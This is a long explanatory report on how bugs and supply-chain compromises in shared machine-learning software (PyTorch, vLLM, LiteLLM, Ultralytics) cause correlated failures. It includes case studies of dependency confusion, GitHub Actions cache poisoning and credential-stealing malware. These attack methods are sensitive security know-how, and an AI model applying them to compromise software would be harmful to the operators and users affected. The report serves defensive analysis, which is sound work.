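# Bugs and Compromises in Shared Machine-Learning Software as a Cause of Correlated Failures

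## The software that AI systems share, and why it undermines independence

A chatbot, coding assistant or content filter consists of a trained model and the ordinary software that runs it. The model is a large file of numbers called weights. Other programs load the weights, do the arithmetic, keep track of who asked what, and send back the answer. Together, these programs make up the software stack. Much of it is open source, and many companies build theirs from the same few components, so two services with different owners and different models may run largely the same code.

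People who add a second safeguard or supplier usually count on the two not failing at the same time. But if both use the same library, a bug in it or a malicious release of it can make them fail together. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that two or more components fail within a short time from one shared cause.

### From the user's question to the chip

Suppose an employee types a question into a company's chatbot. The application, the program with the text box, adds the company's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, then sends everything as one request.

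In many companies the request goes next to a gateway, a program that passes requests to many model providers and holds the access keys for them. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, provides a single interface to more than 100 providers, according to its documentation. It also tracks spending, stores answers for reuse, runs filters against personal data and hostile instructions, and switches to a backup provider when the usual one fails. Even if the two providers have nothing else in common, requests to both pass through the same gateway.

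The last program in the chain is the serving engine, which loads a model and uses it to answer requests. vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM are three widely used engines. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM handles a request. The engine splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model works with, and puts the request in a queue. A scheduler then picks the requests to process in the next step. Producing a new token requires intermediate results for all the earlier ones, which the engine stores in a key-value cache, in blocks of 16 tokens by default. Many requests open with identical text, such as a company's standing instructions. With prefix caching, the engine computes a short fingerprint of each block and reuses the stored results if it finds a match.

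The next step is the forward pass, in which vLLM joins the waiting requests into one long sequence and runs them through the model's weights together. Position numbers and masks confine each request to its own tokens, and they are the only things that keep one user's text separate from another's. The pass produces a score for every possible next token. The engine picks a token, turns it back into text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete.

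A numerical library, usually PyTorch, handles the arithmetic in that pass. It supplies matrix multiplication and similar operations and runs them on graphics processors (GPUs). Different engines can share the same library. vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM all build on PyTorch, according to a testimonial on SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters* page.

A compiler translates the operations into instructions for a particular chip. Triton lets programmers write GPU routines, known as kernels, in Python and compiles them for several makes of hardware. The vLLM project has a Triton version of attention, usually the most performance-critical operation in a language model. It takes about 800 lines of code and runs from the same source on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs. vLLM uses it by default on AMD's chips, and as the fallback when it cannot load its other attention packages. An operator who switches chipmakers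 for safety may therefore still run the same kernel. Any mistake in the kernel's source would remain after the switch, though a mistake in how Triton translates it for one chip might not.

### Code that nobody at the company chose

Programmers distribute components like these as packages. A package is a bundle of code with a name, a version number and a list of its dependencies, which are the other packages it needs. Anyone can download packages from a public server called a package registry. The main registry for the programming language Python is the Python Package Index, or PyPI. When an engineer installs vLLM, the installer downloads vLLM's dependencies, then the dependencies of those packages, and so on until nothing is missing.

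vLLM's own list runs to dozens of entries. PyPI Stats, a website with data about the registry's packages, shows PyTorch on it, along with packages for fetching web pages, opening images and reading configuration files. Another entry, xgrammar, does most of the work when vLLM has to force an answer into a fixed format, and Gordic notes that this is third-party code. The engineer asked for one package. The authors of that package, and the authors of its dependencies, picked the rest.

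Packages that depend on LiteLLM seldom fixed an exact version. For *LiteLLM Hack*, FutureSearch checked all 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on it directly. Of these, 1,388 set only a minimum version, 283 set no limit, and just 209 fixed one safe version. When a package sets only a minimum, a fresh install normally fetches the newest release, so two installs a week apart can produce different programs even if the company installing them hasn't changed its own code.

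vLLM's developers ran into this themselves. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed on the Wednesday, with nothing in the intervening code changes to explain it. Hours later the team found the reason: FlashInfer, a package of GPU kernels, had published a new version, and the build had quietly picked it up. The developers now pin every package in their test system, indirect dependencies included, to an exact version.

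The chain of dependencies can be so long that the person at the end doesn't know the package is there. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes a developer whose code editor started a plugin that needed LiteLLM. The installer fetched a version that attackers had uploaded minutes before.

### How many systems run these components

Download counts are the usual measure of a package's reach. PyTorch had 86.8 million downloads in the 30 days to early June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *torch* page. LiteLLM's Python package had 92.2 million in the month before October 10, 2026, according to LiteLLM's documentation. Luu put vLLM at more than 5.6 million installs a month as of July.

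These figures count downloads, not users. The PyTorch number includes downloads by automated test servers, which may download a project's packages again each time a programmer changes something, so one busy team can account for thousands of downloads. Other installs go uncounted. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the counts "highly inaccurate", partly because the installer keeps local copies of packages, and reinstalling from one never reaches the registry. Many organizations also download through mirrors, which are private copies of the registry, and PyPI Stats notes that mirrors do not report their downloads. Nobody can say how far these errors cancel out for a given package, so the figures above don't show that LiteLLM has more users than PyTorch.

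A count of the hardware running a program is more useful than a measure of website traffic, and one exists for vLLM. Smith's April 2026 slides, *Project Update*, put the number of GPUs running vLLM around the clock at more than 500,000. This is the project's own figure, given without a method, and a few very large operators could account for much of it.

How widely a bug spreads also depends on which versions contain it. Over the quarter before June, PyTorch 2.11.0 made up 28.1% of PyTorch's downloads on pepy.tech. A bug found only in that release would have been in just over a quarter of downloads. That share is far short of all PyTorch users, but much larger than one would expect if the users were independent.

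### Why the multiplication fails

Engineers often calculate the probability of a complex failure with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into combinations of basic failures. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out the method. The unwanted event is at the top of the tree, and gates below it connect the failures that could cause it. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

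Suppose a chatbot has two filters, one that checks the question and one that checks the answer, and each misses 1 harmful request in 100. Assume for simplicity that the model itself always complies, so a harmful answer gets out whenever both filters miss (an AND gate). The chance of this is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, only if the two filters' misses are independent.

Now follow 10,000 harmful requests through. The first filter misses 100 of them. What matters from here on is how many of *those* 100 the second filter also misses. In symbols,

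P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If the two are unrelated, the last term is the second filter's ordinary rate, 1 in 100, and one request gets through. This is what independence means, and the simple multiplication is correct only in this case.

But suppose both filters run on the same serving engine, and all their misses come from one intermittent fault in it that makes both filters pass everything while it lasts. The second filter then misses all 100. Tested separately, each filter still fails 1 time in 100. The pair also fails 1 time in 100, so the second filter adds no protection.

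Real cases presumably lie in between, but even a small overlap sharply raises the number of requests that get past both filters. If the engine fault causes just 10 of each filter's 100 misses, both filters miss those 10 requests, so at least 10 in 10,000 get through instead of the one predicted by multiplying the miss rates. Engineers call the fraction of misses that come from the shared fault, here one tenth, the beta factor. Filters can also fail together for reasons other than shared software. For example, two models trained on the same examples may miss the same phrasing, whatever they run on.

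### Cause, coupling factor and trigger

A defect in shared software makes systems fail together only if it reaches those systems and something triggers it. A vLLM release from May 2026 illustrates this.

Version 0.20.0 of vLLM contained a bug that broke gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, but only when the operator split the model across several GPUs. The bug is the cause. The coupling factor is whatever the failing components share that lets one cause affect them all, in this case the same version of vLLM. The trigger is the local condition that turns a dormant defect into a failure, here running gpt-oss split across several Blackwell GPUs. An operator running version 0.20.0 on older chips had the same defect but would never have noticed it.

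Such triggers help explain how serious bugs get through careful testing. Luu reports that none of the project's tests at the time ran the affected model end to end on that hardware. The developers have since added such tests, which by July covered 17 pairings of model and hardware every night. That is still a small sample, since vLLM supports more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator, though probably nobody uses most of the possible pairings.

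How closely failures cluster also depends on what triggers the bug. When a company runs two copies of a service for redundancy, both usually have the same software version, model and chips, so whatever triggers the bug in one will trigger it in the other. Unrelated users of the same version differ in many other ways, so many of them won't encounter the bug.

### Whose failures coincide

"Correlated failure" can refer to quite different events, depending on whose systems fail together.

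Inside a single system, one fault could disable several safeguards at once, as with the two filters. The AND gate would then give much less protection than its designers believed.

A fault at a single provider can affect many customers at once, even if the safeguards are adequate. Thousands of applications send their requests to the same deployment, so they can all encounter the fault within the same hour, in the same version and with much the same trigger. However, one team can fix it for all of them.

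Unrelated operators who have each installed the same package are the most loosely connected group. Their versions and settings vary, which limits the damage. But no central team can fix their machines, and nobody has a full list of them, so each operator has to hear of the problem and act on it.

Nuclear safety analysts make a similar distinction. NRC guidance on plant risk models covers groups of similar components that one cause could disable, and treats failures across reactor units as a separate topic. The distinction matters because a number from one setting can be badly misleading in another. For example, a bad release that reaches one operator in fifty is a modest event for the industry, but it may disable all of that operator's filters at once.

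### Accidents and attacks

An accidental bug can occur anywhere in a program, and its trigger may be a rare combination of conditions that few users ever meet. In a supply-chain compromise, by contrast, an attacker chooses the target and reaches victims through software they already trust and install. Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, often with names that imitate well-known ones. PyPI's *Incident Report* contrasts this with the rarer malware that attackers insert into widely used packages, which already have many users when the malicious version is released.

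Attackers also choose targets for the access they provide. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* observes that the group behind the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM had targeted tools that can read credentials as part of their normal work. LiteLLM is such a tool, a gateway that holds keys to several model providers. Attackers can also choose what triggers the malicious code. One of the two malicious LiteLLM versions ran its payload every time Python started, which would happen on practically any machine with the package.

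This makes the risk of attack harder to estimate. A project's history of bugs gives at least a rough idea of how many more to expect, but a clean record is much less useful for judging the chance of a compromise, because the popularity that makes a package seem well tested also makes it worth attacking.

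## How one malicious release reaches many machines: torchtriton and Ultralytics

An attacker can reach a popular package's users without breaking into the package itself. In December 2022 someone reached users of PyTorch by registering an unclaimed name on PyPI. Two years later an attacker tampered with the automated process that builds Ultralytics, a widely used package for recognizing objects in images, causing it to publish a cryptocurrency miner. Both incidents are well documented, but nobody knows how many machines either one affected.

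### Two packages named torchtriton

Most people use the stable versions of PyTorch, which the developers release after testing. The developers also publish nightly builds, automatic daily snapshots of the latest code. In late 2022, the nightly builds for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which contained the Triton compiler. The developers kept this package on their own server, or index, rather than on PyPI.

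Anyone installing a nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer, therefore had pip search both PyTorch's index, which it needed for the build itself, and PyPI, which it needed for everything else. This worked until someone uploaded a different package named torchtriton to PyPI, and pip began installing that one. Security researchers call it dependency confusion when a user expects a package from one server and the installer fetches another of the same name from somewhere else.

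In their notice about the attack, PyTorch's developers (2022) wrote that PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes. *PEP 708*, a proposal to change Python's packaging standards (Stufft, 2023), describes the process more exactly. pip puts the matching files from every server into one list, drops any that don't suit the machine or fail to match a checksum the user has specified, and picks the "best" of the rest, whichever server it came from. The best file is usually the one with the highest version number, and the uploader chooses that number.

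The developers learned of the fake package at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on Friday, December 30, and published their warning the next day. It applied to everyone who had used pip to install a nightly build on Linux since December 25. Users of the stable releases were unaffected.

The fake package contained an extra program that, according to PyTorch, collected the names of the machine and the user, along with the environment variables, where many programs keep passwords and access keys. It also copied the machine's list of accounts, the user's SSH keys (which give access to other computers), and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, skipping large ones. It sent all this to the uploader as encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn a web address into a numerical one.

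The program ran only when other code imported triton, which PyTorch does not do by default, so many people who installed the package may have lost nothing. But a user in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* pointed out that TorchDynamo was a major reason to try the nightly builds. TorchDynamo is part of PyTorch's newer compiler, which relies on Triton to generate GPU code, so nightly users were probably more likely than most to import triton.

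The uploader said the package was research. Its PyPI description said that it was not the real torchtriton and that its purpose was to discover dependency confusion. In a statement reproduced in TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise*, the uploader apologized for taking so much data and explained that collecting less had often not been enough to identify the affected companies. The uploader also claimed to have reported the problem to Facebook on December 29 and to have deleted everything. Some experts were doubtful because an ethical researcher doesn't need SSH keys, and because the program was obfuscated and used known tricks to avoid analysis. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* noted that nobody had verified the claim and advised users to replace their keys anyway. This was sensible whatever the motive, because the keys had already been sent from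 their machines.

PyTorch's developers took down the affected nightly builds and renamed the dependency pytorch-triton. They also put an empty placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. Users had to uninstall the fake package and clear pip's local cache, which might otherwise have supplied it again.

The placeholder protected PyTorch, but the same attack can work against any organization that combines its own index with PyPI. Stufft proposed that an installer stop with an error when it finds a name on several servers, unless the servers declare that it is the same project. Python's developers accepted this provisionally, on condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip all implemented it. Three years later the conditions were still unmet, and in 2026 the developers rejected the proposal. Sarahan (2024), in *PEP 766*, describes another approach. By default, uv,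 a newer installer, searches the indexes in order and moves to the next only if the current one has no suitable version. If a user had listed PyTorch's index first, uv would have found the real torchtriton there and never looked at PyPI.

### Ultralytics and the poisoned cache

The company Ultralytics publishes a Python package of the same name, which runs the YOLO models for finding and classifying objects in images. According to ReversingLabs, the package had been downloaded about 60 million times when the attack took place. Other software depends on it, including popular add-ons for the image-generation program ComfyUI.

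Like most open-source Python projects, Ultralytics used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's tests and builds its releases on temporary machines. Each job starts on a clean machine. To save the time of downloading the same dependencies for every job, GitHub lets a job save files in a cache, and later jobs in the same project can restore them.

Khan (2024), in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, showed how an attacker can use this to move from one job to another. Projects often run automatic checks on code that strangers submit, and may give those checks few privileges. But if a stranger's code can write to the cache, it can leave altered files there, and the job that builds the official release may restore them. Woodruff (2025), in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, explains that this attack, called build-cache poisoning, worked because GitHub did not enforce a boundary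 between the caches of different branches (separate lines of work on the same code).

Woodruff's analysis and the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) give the sequence of events on December 4, 2024 (all times are UTC):

1. From 19:33, a GitHub user called openimbot proposed two changes to Ultralytics' code, as anyone may. The names of the branches that held the changes contained commands.
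2. An automatic formatting job ran on each proposal with the main project's privileges. It inserted the branch name into a command line, and the machine carried out the commands.
3. The commands stole the project's credentials, including one for writing to the cache. The attacker used it to store altered files there.
4. At 20:50 the project's bot account started a new release. Woodruff presumes that the attacker was controlling the bot, and had also removed a check on who could publish.
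5. The release job restored the altered files, built version 8.3.41 with the miner inside, and uploaded it to PyPI at 20:51.

This took less than 80 minutes. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the official advisory, states that the malicious code was in the files on PyPI but not in the public GitHub repository. Someone who carefully read the repository's code before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

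The Ultralytics attack does not seem to have been sophisticated, although the company's chief executive, Glenn Jocher, called it that. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that Woodruff disagreed with Jocher because people had publicly documented this kind of weakness since at least 2021. GitGuardian recovered the attacker's deleted script and, in *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, identified it as a copy of the demonstration that Khan had published seven months earlier. Khan had also reported a flaw of the same type to Ultralytics in August. According to Snyk, the company fixed it that day and reintroduced it ten days later.

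An attack that needs so little skill is easy to repeat on other projects. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, scanned the automation files of Python projects on GitHub in May 2026. In about 15,000 of them, a privileged job restored a cache that a less trusted job could write to. Of these, 1,348 also had the kind of trigger that gave the attacker access at Ultralytics. Nesbitt treats these numbers as upper limits because a project may have protective settings that the files do not show. Attackers did use the same route that month to publish malicious versions of two more AI packages.

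### Four malicious versions in three days

Ultralytics removed version 8.3.41 on the morning of December 5. A few hours later, a release started from Jocher's account put version 8.3.42 on PyPI with the same miner in it. The company presumably meant this release as a clean replacement and had not yet realized that the cache was the problem. It removed 8.3.42 after an hour and then published two clean versions.

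On December 7 the attacker uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's build process. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* found that this second round relied on an old access token. Ultralytics had switched to short-lived credentials for its releases, but the build machines still had access to the token, and nobody had revoked it even after the first two malicious releases. PyPI could tell the rounds apart because only the first had left signed build records.

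The four versions did not all do the same thing. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) examines the code in each. The times below come from Snyk's timeline.

| Version | On PyPI (UTC) | Time available | When the code ran | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | Dec. 4, 20:51 to Dec. 5, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | When a program created a YOLO model | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux and Mac |
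| 8.3.42 | Dec. 5, 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 h | When a program created a YOLO model | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux and Mac |
| 8.3.45 | Dec. 7, 01:41 to 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | When a program imported the package | Sent out environment variables and a list of files |
| 8.3.46 | Dec. 7, 02:27 to 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | When a program imported the package | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux |

The last two versions overlapped, so PyPI was offering at least one malicious version for just under 22 hours. A version's time on PyPI can also exaggerate how many machines it reached. Version 8.3.45 was available for more than eight hours, but it was the newest version for only the first 45 minutes. After that, anyone who installed Ultralytics without naming a version would normally have received 8.3.46.

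### How users noticed

The miner was XMRig, a common program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero. Mining uses all the processing power available, so its effects were easy to see. Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks on Google's computers, forbids mining and checks for it automatically. Less than three hours after the first malicious release, a Colab user complained that Google had blocked their account for mining.

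That complaint went to Google. Ultralytics received its first report at 05:34 the next morning, when someone noted that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. A minute later a user of a ComfyUI add-on reported mining, and at 07:50 someone else reported a processor running at 100%. Ultralytics removed the version at 09:15, more than nine hours after the Colab complaint. That delay made up about three quarters of the time 8.3.41 was available.

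The delay was shorter in the second round. Khan announced at 04:00 on December 7 that versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were malicious, but they stayed on PyPI for another six hours.

To remove the malicious Ultralytics releases faster, someone would have had to connect the reports and act on them overnight. A quieter program would have been harder to remove quickly. Woodruff concluded that "we got very lucky that the attacker did something relatively harmless and noisy". The fake torchtriton took files without any visible effect on the machine and stayed up for about five days, though the holidays may partly explain that.

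### Downloading, installing and running

A malicious package does harm only after a computer downloads the file from the registry, installs it where Python can find it, and later runs the code. The number of computers that reach each step can be very different, though people often quote the number of downloads as if it were the number of victims.

The published figures for torchtriton are download counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reports more than 2,300 downloads in the week to January 1, 2023, and describes them as developers, although PyPI does not count people. Wiz reports more than 3,000 downloads by the time the package was removed, compared with roughly 1.5 million for PyTorch's main package over the same period.

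That is about one fake download for every 500 of the main package, which is a rough measure of scale but not of the fraction of users exposed. Only users of nightly builds were at risk, and the 1.5 million figure does not measure how many of them there were. The fraction exposed must have been far higher among those users, since pip installed the fake package by default during those five days. It was probably small among PyTorch users in general. Paul Ducklin of the security firm Sophos, quoted in Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*, guessed that most had escaped because they didn't use nightly builds, weren't working over the holidays, or both.

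The number of affected machines can exceed the download count, even though some people who downloaded the package never imported triton. If an engineer installs a nightly build once, saves the result as a disk image, and starts 50 servers from that image, PyPI counts one download for 50 installed copies.

For Ultralytics, even the number of downloads is unclear, because none of the incident reports gives a total for the four malicious versions. The figure of about 60 million covers the package's whole history, nearly all of it before the attack.

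There is, however, a little data on how often one of them, version 8.3.45, ran. It sent its stolen data to two web addresses, one for Linux and one for Mac, at a free service that kept only the first 100 messages for each. Schulz and colleagues opened the logs. Each run sent two messages, so a full log represents about 50 runs.

The Linux log received its first message 51 seconds after the version appeared on PyPI and was full 43 seconds later. Its messages came from 24 internet addresses. Of the 50 runs it recorded, 44 were on GitHub Actions, four were on Amazon's machine-learning service SageMaker, and two were on Google Colab. The Mac log filled in 70 seconds, and all 50 of its runs were on GitHub Actions.

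These figures count executions, the measure we want, but they cover less than three minutes of an attack that lasted hours. At the same pace, there would have been about 3,000 runs on Linux alone in the 45 minutes before the attacker released the next version. Schulz and colleagues warn that the number would not have kept growing at that pace. One project can start dozens of test jobs at once, and a handful of projects that test against every new release could account for most of the runs in the first minute.

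A run on GitHub Actions doesn't mean that someone's working AI system failed, either, since most machines that run these jobs are deleted when the job ends. But they may hold credentials for publishing software, as Ultralytics' own build machines did. Stealing the environment variables from one of them could be worth far more to an attacker than mining cryptocurrency on it for a few minutes.

### How the two attacks compare

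Both attacks reached people through an ordinary installation command, but the conditions for harm were different.

| | torchtriton | Ultralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling factor | A nightly build of PyTorch, installed on Linux with pip | A new installation or update that fetched the latest version |
| Trigger | Importing triton | Creating a YOLO model, or just importing the package |
| Exposure window | About five days | Just under 22 hours, in three separate periods |
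| Harm | Theft of keys and personal files | Stolen computing time and, in one version, stolen environment variables |

How often the malicious code ran depended heavily on what triggered it. Importing triton was unusual, so a machine could hold the fake package for days without running it. In the first two malicious versions of Ultralytics, creating a YOLO model started the miner. Because that is the main reason for installing Ultralytics, nearly everyone who used those versions on Linux or a Mac would have started it. In the last two versions, importing the package was enough.

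Most PyTorch users were on stable releases, which the fake torchtriton package did not affect. But if a research group reinstalled nightly builds on all its Linux machines every morning, and one machine had the fake package, the rest probably did too. Likewise, a company that updated two Ultralytics image filters together on the night of December 4 could have installed the miner on both, even if the filters used different YOLO models.

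The exposure window is the period when new machines could install the malicious version, and the harm can continue after it closes. Removing a package from PyPI does not remove it from the computers that already have it, so a miner keeps running until someone stops it. Stolen keys work until their owner replaces them. Ultralytics had taken down the first two malicious versions by the afternoon of December 5, but the attacker was still able to publish two more on December 7.

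## How stolen credentials carry a compromise from one project to the next

The Ultralytics attacker returned using a token that nobody had revoked. A stolen credential can also give an attacker access to a different project. The machine that builds a package often holds the key for publishing it, and it also installs and runs many other people's packages. If one of those is malicious, it can read the key and send it to an attacker, who then publishes a malicious version of the package that the machine builds. Other build machines install that version, and they hold publishing keys of their own. According to PyPI, the cycle continues as long as it yields new credentials.

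In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised a security scanner, then the LiteLLM gateway, and then a telephony package, all within eight days.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. TeamPCP stole an access token for Trivy's code about three weeks before the main attack, according to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026). The group got the token through an automation job that gave strangers' code too many privileges, much as the attacker had got into Ultralytics.

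Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the attackers then published a malicious version of the scanner on March 19 and tampered with Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step that projects add to their own automation. Projects usually refer to an action by a tag, a label such as a version number, and anyone who controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so a project that had used the same version of the action for months could start running that code without changing anything.

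That code searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled Aqua's. If the upload failed, it tried to use the victim's GitHub token to post the data in a new public repository. Trend Micro notes that the real scan then ran and produced its normal output, so nothing in the results revealed the theft.

TeamPCP began to use the stolen credentials almost at once.

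| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| March 19 | Put credential-stealing code into Trivy and its GitHub actions |
| March 20 | Began spreading a worm through at least 47 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript |
| March 22 | Renamed 44 repositories in Aqua's internal GitHub account |
| March 23 | Compromised two GitHub actions and two code-editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company |
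| March 24 | Published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| March 27 | Published Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 |

The npm worm automated the whole cycle. It collected npm tokens from each infected machine, looked up which packages each token could publish, raised their version numbers, and republished them with a copy of itself inside. It also fetched each package's original description so that the new release would look normal.

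LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check during its builds. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses that together led to the theft of the project's publishing keys. The build did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it could pick up the malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scan could read every key stored there, although it needed none of them. That environment permanently held the keys for publishing to PyPI and to the registries for Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of a program with everything it needs.

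The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway server, so people who used LiteLLM only as a library did not trigger it. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that Python executes every time it starts, whatever program it runs.

Both versions stole SSH keys, passwords, cloud credentials and build secrets. They also installed a small program that repeatedly checked the attackers' server for more code to run. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that one system manages, the malware tried to spread to the others. If a company kept its gateway, its content filters and backup copies of both on one cluster, a single installation could have compromised them all.

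A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. The startup file in 1.82.8 launched another copy of Python, which ran the startup file again, and this repeated endlessly. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reports that one of the company's engineers found a laptop frozen by about 11,000 processes. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which at first took the processes for harmless tooling and did not identify the malware until 11:40. Version 1.82.7 had no such startup file, so the theft would probably have gone on for longer if the attackers had not released 1.82.8.

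The attackers also tried to keep the news from spreading. Hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, and the project owner's account closed it as "not planned", according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026). Unrelated operators depend on such discussions to learn that they need to act.

### How many installations received the bad versions

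PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. FutureSearch, using PyPI's public download records, counted 46,996 in 46 minutes. The counts differ mostly because they stop at different times.

FutureSearch ended its estimate of the exposure at 11:25, when it believed PyPI had quarantined the project (blocked all downloads of it). But its own engineer downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58. This fits PyPI's timeline, which puts the first report at 11:58 as well, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine at about 13:11. LiteLLM's developers, like FutureSearch, put the exposure at about 40 minutes, while Snyk put it at about three hours. PyPI's timeline is the one to use, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and the engineer's download supports that timeline.

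The two download counts are then compatible. FutureSearch's figure is about 1,020 downloads a minute. The other 72,000 or so came over the remaining 106 minutes, at about 680 a minute. The pace may have dropped because warnings began to circulate shortly after noon.

Nearly a third of the downloads in FutureSearch's count were of version 1.82.7, whose malware many users never triggered. Version 1.82.8 was far more dangerous, because the next Python program to start on the machine would run the malware.

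PyPI also used its total to estimate how many installations fetch whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally had 15 to 20 million downloads a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, which makes about 1,500 to 2,000 downloads a minute, and PyPI settled on roughly 1,700. Over the 152 minutes of the attack, the calculation is

1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 downloads expected

119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

The result is 39% with 20 million downloads a week and 53% with 15 million. PyPI reports it as 40 to 50%.

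The true share was probably somewhat lower. The weekly average includes nights and weekends, but the attack took place on a Tuesday, in the middle of the European working day, when more people than usual would have been installing software.

The 46% is a share of the downloads made *during the attack*, not of all LiteLLM users, most of whom presumably installed nothing in those two and a half hours. If a company installs the newest LiteLLM once a month, at a random time, the chance that it does so within a given 152 minutes is 152 ÷ 43,200, or about 1 in 280. A build system that installs the newest version every hour is practically certain to install the bad one. The exposed fraction, the share of all users who receive the bad version, therefore depends on how often people install as well as on whether they install a fixed version, and no source has the data to calculate it for LiteLLM.

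FutureSearch found that 88% of the packages depending directly on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. This need not conflict with the 46% figure, because the 88% counts every package equally, however few people use it. An application can also keep its own list of exact versions, which protects it even if the packages it uses would accept any version.

### Telnyx, and what became of the stolen data

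Three days after the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for adding telephone services to software. Importing the package started the malware, which downloaded the rest of its code inside a sound file. PyPI quarantined the project after 3 hours and 42 minutes. According to Datadog, on Linux machines the malware encrypted stolen data with the same public key as in the LiteLLM attack. The shared key is strong evidence that the same people were responsible for both attacks.

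PyPI attributes both the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises to tokens exposed through Trivy. If that is right, one theft led to both attacks, and removing LiteLLM's malicious versions sooner would not have protected Telnyx. The order of events suggests instead that the LiteLLM malware stole Telnyx's publishing key, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

The consequences for LiteLLM's users took months to emerge. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases may have stolen credentials from more than 2,500 organizations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The pipeline count is larger than PyPI's count of downloads, so it must measure something else. It may include machines that installed from private copies of the registry, or pipelines that the thieves could have reached with stolen keys.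 Four days later, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that data from some of the affected organizations had leaked online.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM's developers separated the stages of their build and stopped storing permanent publishing keys in it. In October an attacker got past these defenses with a key that the developers had made public. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the maintainers' account.

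On May 27 someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file, and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

The agents on this platform needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. The developers had given them one belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organization, though they could have created a separate account with few privileges. On October 10 the attacker used the master key to get into the platform and took the token. It gave full control of every LiteLLM repository, and GitHub didn't require a second factor to use it because the owner had already passed two-factor authentication when creating it.

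The attacker used this access to run jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then set out to make LiteLLM's release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The attacker first tried to get this change approved normally, and when that failed, used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.

A release still needed two people. Normally an authorized engineer starts it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, the developers had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker change the rule anyway.

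LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. The project's own release system had built and signed it, so its signature was genuine. The team learned of the problem shortly before 13:00. The version was unavailable on PyPI from 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

The Docker images made this attack broader than the one in March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the March attack said that users of the official image were safe because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions and did not use the malicious packages. In October the image itself was malicious. The Korean-language post *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) lists the affected labels, which include "latest" and "main-stable", so operators who chose the stable image over the newest release got the same malware.

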